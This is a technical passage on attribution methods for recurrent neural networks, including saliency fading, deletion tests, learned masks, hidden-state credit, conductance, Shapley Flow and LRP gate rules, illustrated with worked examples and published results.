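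Ismail and her co-authors tested this on artificial series with 100 features and 100 steps of random noise. They added 1 to a block of values in one class and subtracted 1 from the same block in the other, so the correct location of the signal was known. They compared an ordinary LSTM with a modified one that uses "input-cell attention", in which every step receives a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far:

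| Position of the signal | LSTM: accuracy | LSTM: saliency score | Modified LSTM: accuracy | Modified LSTM: saliency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| Steps 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| Steps 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The saliency score measures overlap between the saliency map and the sizes of the input values. It counts the noise as well as the signal, so even a map that marked only the signal would score well below 1.

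The two zeros have different explanations. When the signal came early, the LSTM did little better than guessing, so it had either never learned the signal or failed to keep it, and the blank saliency map fairly reflects what it used. When the signal came in the middle, the LSTM was right 98.6 per cent of the time, so it was using information that the map did not show.

Fading may not fully explain the low scores. In the same experiments, an LSTM that averaged its hidden states over all steps reached 99.9 per cent accuracy on the early signal, but its saliency score was only 0.007. Averaging gives the gradient a short route from the output to every step, so a long chain of Jacobians can't have caused that low score.

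A more realistic test used brain scans. Each series had 38 steps in which a person performed a task, followed by 10 steps of rest, and the model had to identify the task. A model trained only on the rest period did no better than chance. Yet over 70 per cent of the values that the LSTM's saliency map ranked in the top tenth came from the rest period, and removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 2 per cent. Removing the values that the modified LSTM ranked highest lowered the ordinary LSTM's accuracy by 6 per cent, which is good evidence that the ordinary LSTM relied on earlier activity that its own saliency map missed.

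Input-cell attention produces better maps by changing the model. A bank or hospital therefore cannot use the modified model's map to explain a decision that an ordinary LSTM has already made.

### Fading explanations and real forgetting

A network can remember an input perfectly even though the gradient has vanished. Take a hidden state with a single number, starting at $h_0 = 0$:

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t).$$

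As long as all later inputs are 0, the state settles near 0.96 if the first input is 1 and near −0.96 if it is −1, so the state records the sign of the first input. But $\tanh$ is almost flat near these values, so each further step multiplies the gradient by about 0.17. By step 10, the gradient with respect to the first input is about one ten-millionth.

The network $h_t = 0.8\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, by contrast, gradually loses its first input. After 20 more steps, changing that input from 1 to −1 moves the state by only about 0.02. Gradient saliency is close to zero for both this network and the previous one, although only this one has lost the input.

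Integrated gradients can tell them apart. This method averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the real input and multiplies the result by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,i} = (x_{t,i}-x'_{t,i})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,i}}\,d\alpha .$$

The credits add up to the output for the real input minus the output for the baseline. In the $\tanh$ example with a baseline of zeros, only the first input differs from its baseline, so it gets the full 0.96. The credit comes from the start of the path, where the state is not yet saturated and the gradient at step 10 is 512. Software estimates the average gradient from a limited number of points along the path, so it can easily miss such a narrow peak.

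Integrated gradients can also test the model on unrealistic sequences. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, point out that a path from zero scales the whole series together, producing inputs that may never have appeared in training. Their method keeps random segments at their real values while the rest of the series follows the path, so the attributions no longer have to add up to the change in output.

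A more direct check is to change the early input by a realistic amount, keep the other inputs fixed and rerun the model. If the output changes, the model has retained information about the early input. If the output stays the same, the result is ambiguous because a later event may be hiding the effect, as the second alarm hides the first.

LIME and Kernel SHAP make full-sized changes to the input, so vanishing gradients don't affect them directly. When they also favour the latest steps, the model may really depend on those steps. Anokhina and colleagues found that their marginal estimator attributed Dynamic-DeepHit's predictions almost entirely to the last visit, while the conditional one gave more credit to earlier visits. They warn that marginal sampling may overrate the last visit. But Dynamic-DeepHit sends the latest measurement directly to its output layers, so a strong preference for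 it is plausible. Conditional sampling can also credit an earlier visit just because it helps to predict the last one.

Attributions also depend on the data. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026) applied integrated gradients to recommendation models. Credit was spread evenly over time on one set of user histories but rose sharply at the most recent items on another, which is consistent with a task where the latest choices best predict the next one.

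### Deletion tests

On real data, researchers usually score explanations with deletion tests, like those used for GroupSegment-SHAP and TempShap. These tests replace the highest-ranked inputs first and measure how quickly the model's accuracy or output changes. Sarpong and Commey describe two common measures. Comprehensiveness is how much the prediction drops when the top features are removed, and sufficiency is how much it drops when only those features are kept. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) also runs the deletion test with a random ranking and with its own ranking reversed, as controls.

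These tests have the same flaw as the methods they evaluate, because replacing steps creates unrealistic sequences. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) explain in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* that accuracy may fall because the data have become unrealistic, not because the deleted steps were important. As the TempShap results suggested, the test can also favour an explanation that uses the same replacement values. In the DynSHAP study, the deletion test filled gaps with background data, as marginal SHAP does. For DySurv on the liver data, the marginal estimator scored higher than the conditional one (0.0262 against 0.0247), although the conditional one had been closer to the reference values on artificial data.

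For a recurrent model, one alternative is to leave a step out. *READ* (2026), which explains a state-space model for video, replaces removed regions with the clip's average in one version of its tests and feeds the model only the remaining pieces in the other. Leaving pieces out avoids invented values, but it also shortens the sequence, so distant events move closer together and the state has fewer steps in which to lose information.

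The outcome of a deletion test also depends on the data. *NVExplain* (2026) replaced the top-ranked past values with averages and counted how often the forecast changed enough to pass its test:

| Pass rate | TimeSHAP | Integrated gradients | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 99.1% | 83.8% | 13.9% |
| Exchange rates | 67.6% | 83.8% | 17.3% |
| Influenza | 44.4% | 76.1% | 17.0% |
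| Weather | 64.8% | 48.5% | 7.4% |

Both methods clearly beat a random ranking, so they find inputs that affect the forecast. Which method is better depends on the data set. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of replacement in its image tests because earlier work had shown that the choice of replacement can affect the scores.

Another problem with deleting many inputs at once, identified by Jang and colleagues, is that their effects can cancel out. Suppose four inputs contribute 0.4, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 to an output. A perfect ranking places the first two highest, but deleting both leaves the output unchanged. A poor ranking places the last two highest, and deleting them changes the output by 0.2, so the poor ranking scores better. Jang and colleagues therefore delete inputs one at a time and add up the absolute changes, which gives 0.8 for the perfect ranking and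 0.2 for the poor one. This corrects the cancellation, but a large change still raises a method's score even if it comes from the model's reaction to an unrealistic sequence.

### Planted signals

With artificial data, researchers can plant a signal and check whether an explanation method identifies it. In a 2020 benchmark, Ismail and colleagues used 70 such data sets and reported results only for models with over 95 per cent accuracy. They replaced deleted values with fresh draws from the process that generated the data, so that deletion did not create unrealistic series. This replacement is possible only when the process is known.

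For LSTMs, deleting the inputs that the explanations ranked highest did not lower accuracy clearly more than deleting random ones. The methods tested included integrated gradients, Deep SHAP and sampled Shapley values. Across model types, explanations often found the right time steps but marked nearly every feature within them as important. In most cases, the methods whose top-ranked inputs caused the steepest fall in accuracy when deleted were also the worst at locating the planted signal, so relying on deletion scores alone is seriously risky.

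The benchmark's remedy scores time steps and features separately. It masks each time step and measures how much the whole explanation changes. For the steps that matter, it masks each feature in the same way, then multiplies the time and feature scores. On one data set, this raised a combined measure of precision and recall for gradient saliency from 0.225 to 0.335. That result comes from a convolutional network. The procedure also needs many more runs of the explanation method.

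A model may not use all of a planted signal. If ten steps carry the same information, a network can be accurate after reading only one, and an explanation that marks only that step will score badly even though it is faithful. This is less of a problem in arithmetic tasks, where the correct credit follows from the sum itself.

### Learned masks

A learned mask assigns every cell of the series a number between 0 and 1. The method adjusts all the numbers together, rather than scoring inputs one by one, to find a small set of cells that accounts for the prediction. DynaMask replaces the masked cells with local averages or blurred values and penalises abrupt changes over time. ExtremalMask also learns the replacement values, which may produce more realistic sequences.

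Yadav and Subbian recommend such masks for intensive care. For their two patients, the masks changed smoothly and gave higher scores shortly before circulatory failure began. But they had no correct answer to compare the masks with, and DynaMask's penalty makes smooth masks likely whether or not what the model relied on changed smoothly. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) does have planted signals to compare against. In one example, its learned mask matches the signal's peaks, while integrated gradients marks too large an area.

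Tests on a recurrent model are less favourable. Jang and colleagues explained a single-layer GRU that predicts deaths in intensive care, and compared ExtremalMask and ContraLSP, another learned mask, with integrated gradients:

| Method | Accuracy after masking 20% at once (lower is better) | Total change, 50 points one at a time (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ContraLSP | 0.921 | 0.013 |
| ExtremalMask | 0.932 | 0.204 |
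| Integrated gradients | 0.974 | 0.342 |

Learned masks score best on the standard test but not on the one that prevents opposing effects from cancelling. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the masks giving no weight to inputs that count against the prediction. In a test similar to the standard one, which masked 10 per cent of the points, they ranked integrated gradients by signed value instead of size, so that inputs pushing the prediction in the same direction came first. This change alone improved the method's score from 0.974 to 0.855 (lower is better), ahead of every learned mask they tried. The standard test therefore seems to reward agreement in sign more than accuracy.

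Learned masks have had mixed results in tests with planted signals. On one artificial data set, ContraLSP's recall (the share of the signal it found) was 0.851, compared with 0.433 for integrated gradients. On another, ExtremalMask's recall was 0.012. Learned masks may therefore work well when their assumptions suit the data, but the evidence doesn't support treating them as a general remedy.

Learned masks may also share the bias towards recent steps. Training a mask usually relies on gradients, which in a recurrent model pass back through the same chain of Jacobians. If the gradient for an early event has vanished, it does little to keep that event in the mask, while the penalty on the mask's size pushes the event's score towards zero. A blank region early in a learned mask is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the information from those steps.

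## Treating the hidden state as a feature

One way to find out whether a model still holds its early inputs might be to treat the hidden state as a player, so that hidden units, or whole states from earlier steps, also receive credit. The calculation is easy to set up, but its result depends on several choices that have no obvious answer. TimeSHAP can treat the earlier state as a single block, which avoids some of these choices but gives no detail about what the state contains.

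### Two memories with identical outputs

The alarm model works as a latch: its state goes to 1 at the first alarm and stays there. Another network could store all three alarms in a buffer and take their maximum when the query arrives:

$$h_3 = (a_1, a_2, a_3), \qquad y = q \cdot \max(a_1, a_2, a_3).$$

The two networks give the same output for every input, so every coalition of inputs has the same value in both. The SHAP values are therefore also the same, at 1/6 for each alarm and 2/3 for the query. The buffer records when each alarm sounded and the latch does not, but no method that relies only on outputs can detect this difference.

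In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) require attributions to be identical for any two networks that compute the same function, a property they call implementation invariance. A network with spare capacity can represent one function with several sets of weights, and the random start of training may decide which set it ends up with. They argue that credit for the inputs shouldn't depend on this chance outcome. This is a good argument for input attributions, but an attribution with this property cannot identify the memory a network used.

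Treating the units of $h_3$ as players does separate the two networks. With a baseline of 0, the latch's state and the query get 1/2 each, since the output needs both. In the buffer, the two filled slots get 1/6 each and the query gets 2/3. However, the query now gets different credit in the two networks, even though both use it identically.

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* that trained recurrent networks with similar performance on the same task can also have strikingly different internal solutions. Their input attributions may differ somewhat, since similar performance doesn't require identical outputs, but that difference won't necessarily reflect the memory.

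### Credit that depends on the coordinates

Suppose a state has two units, both equal to 1, and the readout adds them: $y = h_1 + h_2 = 2$. With a baseline of zeros, each unit gets a credit of 1. Now describe the same state in axes turned by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt 2} = \sqrt 2, \qquad u_2 = \frac{h_2 - h_1}{\sqrt 2} = 0, \qquad y = \sqrt 2\, u_1 .$$

The output is still 2, but $u_1$ gets a credit of 2 and $u_2$ gets 0. Other coordinates give stranger results. With $u_1 = 3h_1 + 2h_2$ and $u_2 = -2h_1 - h_2$, the readout is $u_1 + u_2$ and the credits are 5 and −3, though their total is still 2.

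In a linear recurrent model, such a change of coordinates can go through the whole network. *Exemplar-Free Continual Learning for State Space Models* (2025) gives the rule. If the model is $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$ with $y_t = C h_t$, and $P$ is any invertible matrix, then a model with the matrices

$$A' = P A P^{-1}, \qquad B' = P B, \qquad C' = C P^{-1}$$

has the state $P h_t$ and the output $C P^{-1} P h_t = C h_t$, the same as before. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) accordingly describes the choice of coordinates as arbitrary. Many state-space models store $A$ as a diagonal matrix, which does single out a set of coordinates, but mainly because it makes the computation cheap.

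The usual reply is that most recurrent networks are not linear. A $\tanh$ network applies $\tanh$ to each unit separately, and an LSTM's gates multiply the memory cell entry by entry. Rotating the state would mix the units, so the rotated network would no longer have this form. For many such networks without redundant units, the outputs determine the weights up to the order and signs of the units. Changing the order or signs doesn't affect the credit each unit receives, because reordering the units only reorders their credits, and if a unit and its outgoing weight both change sign, their product stays the same.

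But large networks usually have redundant units. According to *Parameter symmetries determine representational geometry in overparameterized nonlinear networks*, the known ways to change a network's weights without changing its function add, duplicate or scale its internal activations. Duplication alone can change a unit's credit. If a network keeps two copies of the latch and averages them at the readout, each copy gets 1/4 instead of 1/2. If it takes their maximum, each gets 1/6, and the query's credit rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A unit may therefore get low credit only because the network holds a second copy of it.

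### What an absent state is

The average pulse can replace a missing reading because it is at least a possible pulse, but it is much less clear what should replace a recurrent model's hidden state when its memory is "absent". The replacement could be zeros, the average state over the data, the starting state $h_0$ (a reset), or the state from another run (a swap).

To compare them, let the latch's readout give 1 if the query is on and the state is above 0.5. Let a second network store the same fact the other way round. Its state starts at 1, drops to 0 at the first alarm and stays there, and its readout gives 1 if the query is on and the state is below 0.5. In the data, each alarm sounds independently half the time, so one run in eight has no alarm. The players are $h_3$ and the query, whose baseline is 0:

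| Value of the absent state | Credit to the latch | Credit to the inverted latch |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average state (7/8 or 1/8) | 0 | 0 |
| Reset to $h_0$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Swapped, averaged over runs | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The query gets the rest of the credit in every case. A zero state gives different results for the two networks because it means "no alarm" in one and "alarm" in the other. The average state is one that neither network can be in, and both readouts classify it as an alarm because most runs contain an alarm.

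Resetting and swapping give consistent results, but a reset compares this history with no history, while a swap compares it with a typical one. Since most histories contain an alarm, having one adds little in the swap comparison. Both methods can also create combinations of state and input that never occur in practice, such as a starting state in the middle of a long hospital stay, or one patient's state with another patient's next reading.

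We can also run the network on a baseline input and use the resulting activations as the state baseline. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) do this in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* when they switch off units in an image classifier. With three silent steps as the baseline input, this gives both latches a credit of 1/2. Only the input baseline has to be chosen, and it determines the state baseline in any coordinates.

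### Counting the same effect twice

A state contains the effects of past inputs, so a user who credits both may count the same effect twice. The simplest case is a network that copies one input into its state and then reads it out: $h = x$ and $y = h$, with $x = 1$ and a baseline of 0. The output to explain is 1, and there are at least three ways to share it:

| Rule | Credit to $x$ | Credit to $h$ |
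|---|---|---|
| Explain inputs and state separately | 1 | 1 |
| One game, absent state held at 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One game, absent state recomputed from $x$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under the first rule, the credits add up to 2. Under the second, the input gets no credit because it can affect the output only through the state. Under the third, either player alone can produce the output, as with the two alarms.

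The third rule makes credit depend on how long the network has held the information. If nine successive states carry the input to the output and each is a player, the input and the nine states each get 1/10 of the credit. The input's credit falls as the delay grows, even though its effect on the output does not change.

### Conductance

Conductance avoids double counting by treating the credit of hidden units as input credit in transit. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, start from integrated gradients and use the chain rule to find how much of the result passes through each unit. Shrikumar and Kundaje's team later showed that summing over all inputs gives a simpler formula. For unit $j$ of the state at step $t$, it is

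$$\mathrm{Cond}_{t,j} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{t,j}}\,\frac{d h_{t,j}}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha ,$$

where $\alpha$ goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The first factor is the output's sensitivity to the unit, and the second is the rate at which the unit changes along the path.

In a feed-forward network, the conductances of one hidden layer add up to the whole change in output. A recurrent network also receives inputs after step $t$, which bypass $h_t$. Earlier inputs can affect the output only through $h_t$, so the chain rule gives

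$$\sum_j \mathrm{Cond}_{t,j} = \sum_{k \le t} \mathrm{IG}_k ,$$

where $\mathrm{IG}_k$ is the total integrated-gradients credit of the input at step $k$. For an LSTM, the sum on the left must include the memory cell as well as the exposed state. The two sides are the same credit divided in two ways, by unit and by input. Adding them together, or adding conductances from different steps, would count it more than once.

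For the latch, the path raises the alarms and the query together from 0 to 1. The output along this path is $\alpha^2$, and the state and the query get 1/2 each. The buffer as a whole also gets 1/2, so the total for the memory no longer depends on how the network stores the alarms, but the division among units still does. In the rotated-axes example, conductance gives 1 and 1 in the old coordinates and 2 and 0 in the new ones.

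Like integrated gradients, conductance can credit a unit whose gradient has vanished through saturation. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested it on an image classifier by removing filters, groups of units that detect the same pattern in different places. On 100 images, the correlation between a filter's conductance and the drop in the class score after its removal was 0.79. For the product of gradient and activation, the correlation was 0.92, which they attribute to the test, since removing one filter at a time closely resembles taking a gradient. Removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change the prediction.

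Adding up units' conductances is still a poor guide to the effect of removing several units together. Shrikumar and colleagues reset a tenth of the units in one layer of a digit classifier to their baseline activations and compared the actual change in output with the change predicted from the credits. In the second convolutional layer, DeepLIFT's average error was 43 per cent lower than conductance's. DeepLIFT was also much faster, but it lacks implementation invariance.

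Neither test used a recurrent network. In a recurrent network, conductance inherits the weaknesses of integrated gradients, such as unrealistic sequences along the path. The straight path is also an assumption. Several sets of axioms single it out, but Sarpong and Commey point out that each set fixes the type of method and the path in advance.

### Neuron Shapley

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applies the Shapley formula directly to a network's units. The value $V(S)$ is the network's performance when the units in $S$ work normally and the others are switched off. The method switches off a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of images, because zeros would also change the typical size of the signal that reaches the next layer.

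The method accounts for how units work together, which removing them one at a time does not. In Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, removing the ten with the highest values cut accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing 20 cut it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. When filters were ranked by conductance instead, about twice as many had to be removed to reduce accuracy to chance.

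In another experiment, Ghorbani and Zou looked for filters that lowered a face classifier's accuracy on a test set balanced by sex and skin colour. Switching off the filters with the most negative values raised its accuracy on Black women from 54.7 to 81.9 per cent. The result shows that credit assigned to individual units can guide a repair, even if no one knows what the units represent.

The main assumption is that a unit's average value can reasonably stand in for its absence. This can fail when a unit, like the latch, has two distinct settings and rarely or never takes a value in between. The published experiments also measure each filter's contribution to performance over many images, and a filter that matters for overall accuracy may not matter for one decision. $V$ could instead be the output for a single input. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends the approach to outputs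 with many parts, such as the pixels of a generated face, and gives each unit a separate contribution to each part. For a recurrent model, the parts could be the outputs at successive steps.

Recurrent networks also require a choice between treating a unit as one player and treating it as a new player at every step. With the first option, a unit's credit does not show when it mattered. With the second, 128 units over 200 steps make 25,600 players, more than the number of filters in Inception-v3. Ghorbani and Zou's sampling method concentrates on the units that might rank among the top few. On a smaller network, it needed about a tenth as many samples as ordinary sampling.

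Treating the state at each step as a separate player also divides the credit for a lasting memory. Suppose ten states pass on one signal in turn, and switching off any of them loses it. Neuron Shapley then gives each state 1/10 of the credit, whereas conductance gives each the full credit of 1. Neuron Shapley's credits can be added across steps, but a small value may just mean that the network held the information for a long time.

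Sundararajan and his co-authors show that the two approaches can differ even without any delay. If a function outputs the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and baselines of 0, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and his co-authors consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. The same disagreement arises if the two values belong to hidden units that rise steadily from 0.

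### Shapley Flow

Another way to prevent double counting is to credit the connections between variables. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) does this for inputs that affect one another. In its example, a model uses the season, the rain, a sprinkler and whether the pavement is wet to predict whether the pavement is slippery. The season matters only through the other variables, so ordinary SHAP gives it no credit, while methods that credit root causes may give it all the credit.

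Shapley Flow represents the variables and the model as a graph and starts with every variable at its baseline. It then sends the real values along one route at a time, from a source to the output. Whenever the output changes, each connection on that route is credited with the change. A connection's final credit is its average over the possible orders of the routes.

For any cut that separates the sources from the output, the credits on the connections it crosses must add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, and a connection has the same credit in every cut that includes it. The credit entering an intermediate variable therefore equals the credit leaving it. In the network that copies $x$ into $h$, both connections get a credit of 1, which isn't double counting because they belong to different cuts.

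For the latch, treating each state as one node gives:

| Connection | Credit |
|---|---|
| $a_1 \to h_1$, $h_1 \to h_2$ and $h_2 \to h_3$ | 1/6 each |
| $a_3 \to h_3$ | 1/6 |
| $h_3 \to y$ | 1/3 |
| $q \to y$ | 2/3 |

The final state passes on a credit of 1/3, although it got 1/2 when it and the query were the only players. The difference comes from the rule that all cuts must agree, which keeps the query's credit at 2/3 however much of the network's interior the graph includes. The buffer's two filled slots pass on 1/6 each, so the two memories have the same total credit of 1/3, even though the graph of connections distinguishes them.

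But this example also shows that Shapley Flow adds little if each state is a single node. Each input to a simple recurrent network then has only one route to the output, so the credit on the connection from $h_t$ to $h_{t+1}$ is just the sum of the Shapley values of the inputs up to step $t$. That sum can also be zero when the effects of two events cancel, even though the state carries information about both.

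Making every unit a node would give more detail, but in a network with 100 fully connected units, each step multiplies the number of routes by 100. The orders would have to be sampled, and the credits would again depend on the coordinates.

Shapley Flow needs a complete causal graph. This is a strong assumption for variables in the world, and Wang and colleagues describe the graph they drew for a health survey of 9,932 people as an oversimplification. The assumption is much easier to meet inside a network, because the equations specify every connection. Wang and colleagues tested the method on linear models, where the true effects follow from the weights, and found no error in direct or indirect effects. They did not test recurrent networks.

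Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present a related gradient-based method in *Causal Integrated Gradients*. They change the path of integrated gradients to follow a causal graph, and divide each variable's credit into a direct effect and an effect through the variables that depend on it. They apply the method to finding genes that regulate other genes, and report cutting running times from hours to minutes compared with Shapley methods. The main formula counts indirect effects across only one connection. If a network copied $x$ into $h_1$, then $h_1$ into $h_2$, and read out $h_2$, this formula would give all the credit to $h_1$ and none to $x$. An extension follows longer routes, which a recurrent model would need.

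### Credit by time step

Some users need to know only which steps mattered. *NeuroView-RNN* changes the network to make this easier to read off. Barberan, Alemohammad and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroView-RNN*, feed the hidden states from all steps into one linear classifier, so that the score for each class is a sum with one term per step:

$$y = \sum_{t=1}^{T} V_t^\top \max(0, h_t).$$

Here $V_t$ holds the classifier's weights for step $t$. The terms add up exactly and need no baseline. The modified networks were more accurate than the usual ones on most of 20 time-series data sets, but about two percentage points less accurate on film reviews. However, the sum assigns credit to states, and the value of $h_{10}$ may come from an event at step 2. The network also needs training from scratch, so this method can't explain an existing model's decisions.

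*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) uses SHAP on the hidden states of an ordinary recurrent network for a narrower purpose, to help verify that no small change to an input sequence can alter the network's classification. The verifier calculates a range for the input to each hidden unit's activation function at each step. If the range for a ReLU unit includes zero, the verifier has to use a loose approximation, and the error grows through later steps. The proof may then fail even though the classification is safe.

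The program can tighten the approximation by splitting a unit's range at zero and proving each half separately. Each split can double the work, so the program splits only some units. To choose them, it computes a gradient-based version of SHAP for every hidden unit at every step, with the score of the correct class as the output. Among the units whose ranges include zero, it selects the five with the largest credits and splits them in order of time, because an early split also tightens the ranges at later steps.

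Most of the obstacles to crediting hidden units matter less here. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the proof has to deal with individual units anyway. The baselines are random inputs within the permitted range of changes, which suits a question about small changes. The program uses only the ranking, so the credits don't have to add up. Most importantly, a bad ranking can waste time or leave a proof unfinished, but it can't make a false proof succeed.

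For a network with 32 ReLU units and image data arranged as 8-step sequences, splitting made 33 of 47 failed proofs succeed. With 32 steps, it did so for 17 of 50. Splitting also worked on small LSTMs. For one network with 8 units, it made 38 of 49 failed proofs succeed with two steps, but only 15 of 50 with seven steps.

Lin and Hong compared splitting with no splitting, so their results don't show that SHAP chooses better units than choosing at random or by the width of the ranges would. They also acknowledge that different random baselines can change the ranking. A unit that helps to complete a proof about thousands of possible inputs may not have caused the decision on the actual input. Showing that it did would require changing the unit and checking the output.

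## Passing credit backwards through gates and states

Other methods start from the output and work back through the model's equations. Wherever the model added or multiplied numbers, a rule divides the credit among the numbers that went in. The credit therefore passes through the hidden state on its way to the inputs. Most of these methods do not require running the model on altered sequences. The hardest choice is how much credit to give a gate.

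### Relevance through one LSTM step

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the model's output score as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back layer by layer, keeping the total the same. At a weighted sum $z_j = \sum_i w_{ij} x_i$, each term gets a share in proportion to its size:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}\,x_i}{z_j}\,R_j .$$

LRP implementations add a small constant to the denominator in case $z_j$ is close to zero. If the sum includes a bias, the bias receives a share of the relevance that never reaches an input. Relevance passes unchanged through a function such as $\tanh$. Deep SHAP works backwards in a similar way, but it distributes the output's change from a baseline, while LRP distributes the output itself.

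An LSTM's memory cell is a sum of two terms, $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$. Suppose one entry of the old cell is 2, its forget gate is 0.9, and the new content adds 0.2. The new value is then $1.8 + 0.2 = 2$. If a relevance of 2 arrives at this entry, 1.8 goes to the old content and 0.2 to the new.

The old content's term is itself a product of a signal, 2, and a gate, 0.9. The sum rule doesn't cover products, so LRP needs another rule. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) compares four, which would divide the 1.8 as follows. The last two columns show what happens if the signal is −2 and the product −1.8:

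| Rule | Signal 2: gate | Signal 2: signal | Signal −2: gate | Signal −2: signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Half each | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| In proportion to value | 0.56 | 1.24 | 1.47 | −3.27 |
| In proportion to absolute value | 0.56 | 1.24 | −0.56 | −1.24 |

The third rule divides by the sum of gate and signal. With a gate of 0.9 and a signal of −2, that sum is −1.1, so the signal's share is larger in magnitude than the product itself, and the gate's share has the opposite sign to the signal's. As the signal approaches −0.9, the sum approaches zero and both shares grow without limit.

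The usual choice for LSTMs is the first rule, which Arras and colleagues proposed in 2017. It is weak when the gate responds to the input. Suppose the forget gate would have been 0.1 without a keyword at step $t$. The keyword is then the reason that 1.8 of the old content survived instead of 0.2. The rule accounts for how far the gate is open, since a gate at 0.1 would have reduced the old content's share to 0.2, but it gives the keyword no credit for opening the gate.

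The GRU form of the alarm model is an extreme case, because each alarm is only a gate for a constant content of 1. If the query counts as the gate at the readout, the first rule gives all the credit to that constant and none to the alarms or the query, although the total is correct.

### Crediting phrases and updates

Contextual decomposition handles a gate by asking which words its value came from. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, choose a phrase and split every state of an LSTM into two parts:

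$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t .$$

The $\beta$ parts come from the phrase alone, and the $\gamma$ parts involve the rest of the sentence. To split a gate or a $\tanh$, the method averages over the orders in which its inputs could arrive, as a Shapley value does. With two inputs, the first one's share is

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big].$$

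Each gate is now a sum of contributions, so multiplying it by the signal gives several products. Products that involve only the phrase and the model's biases go to $\beta$. Any product of a phrase term and a context term goes to $\gamma$.

In the example, suppose the gate's value consists of 0.1 from the bias and 0.8 from the keyword, while the 2 in the cell came from an earlier word. A phrase containing only the keyword gets 0 credit from this term, one containing only the earlier word gets $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$, and one containing both gets the full 1.8. The difference of 1.6 comes from the combination, and a user would find it only by testing a phrase that includes both words. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that the decomposition assigns interactions to the "irrelevant" part, and adds that it only approximates a phrase's effect on the prediction.

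Phrase scores are useful for language. In the review fragment "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition found "my favorite" strongly positive and "used to be" strongly negative, while other methods rated "favorite" as neutral or negative. Murdoch and his co-authors also compared single-word scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression that ignores word order. On film reviews the correlation was 0.76, against 0.72 for integrated gradients and at most 0.51 for the other methods. On restaurant and shop reviews it was 0.52, within the 0.34 to 0.56 range of the others. But agreement with a model that ignores context is weak evidence that the scores are faithful to an LSTM, which may well treat "favorite" differently after "used to be".

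REAT (Recurrent Attribution) uses gates in a simpler way, as rates of decay. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, start from an update of the form $h_t = \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1} + e_t$, where $\alpha_t$ is the fraction of the old state that survives and $e_t$ is what step $t$ adds. If $w$ holds the readout's weights for one class, the credit for the word at step $t$ is

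$$s_t = w^\top \Big[\,(h_t - \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1}) \odot \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} \alpha_k \Big].$$

The first factor is the word's addition to the state, and the product is the fraction of it that lasts until the end. A GRU fits this form exactly, with $\alpha_t = 1 - z_t$. For an LSTM, REAT has to approximate $\tanh(c_t)$ as $c_t$, which is accurate for small values but not for larger ones, since $\tanh(2)$ is only 0.96.

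In the GRU form of the alarm model, REAT gives the last alarm a credit of 1 and the first alarm a credit of 0. This matches how the network computes its state, unlike the equal credits from SHAP and LIME. But REAT credits a keyword only with what its own step adds, so the keyword gets no credit for preserving older content.

Du and colleagues tested REAT on 142 film-review texts with two parts joined by "but". They deleted the part with the higher credit and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell:

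| Method | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| REAT | 0.311 | 0.318 |
| REAT without gates ($\alpha_t = 1$) | 0.213 | 0.207 |
| Gradient × input | 0.301 | 0.199 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.255 | 0.253 |
| LIME | 0.209 | 0.188 |

The second row shows how much the gates contribute. The test is easy in one respect, since a method only has to pick the right one of two parts. REAT's lead on the GRU is also very small.

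Du and colleagues checked one of REAT's attributions more directly by changing the input. An LSTM had rated a sentence calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" as negative with 99.97 per cent confidence, and REAT gave most of the credit to "terribly". When they replaced that word with "extremely" or "very", the prediction became strongly positive.

### The 2019 comparison

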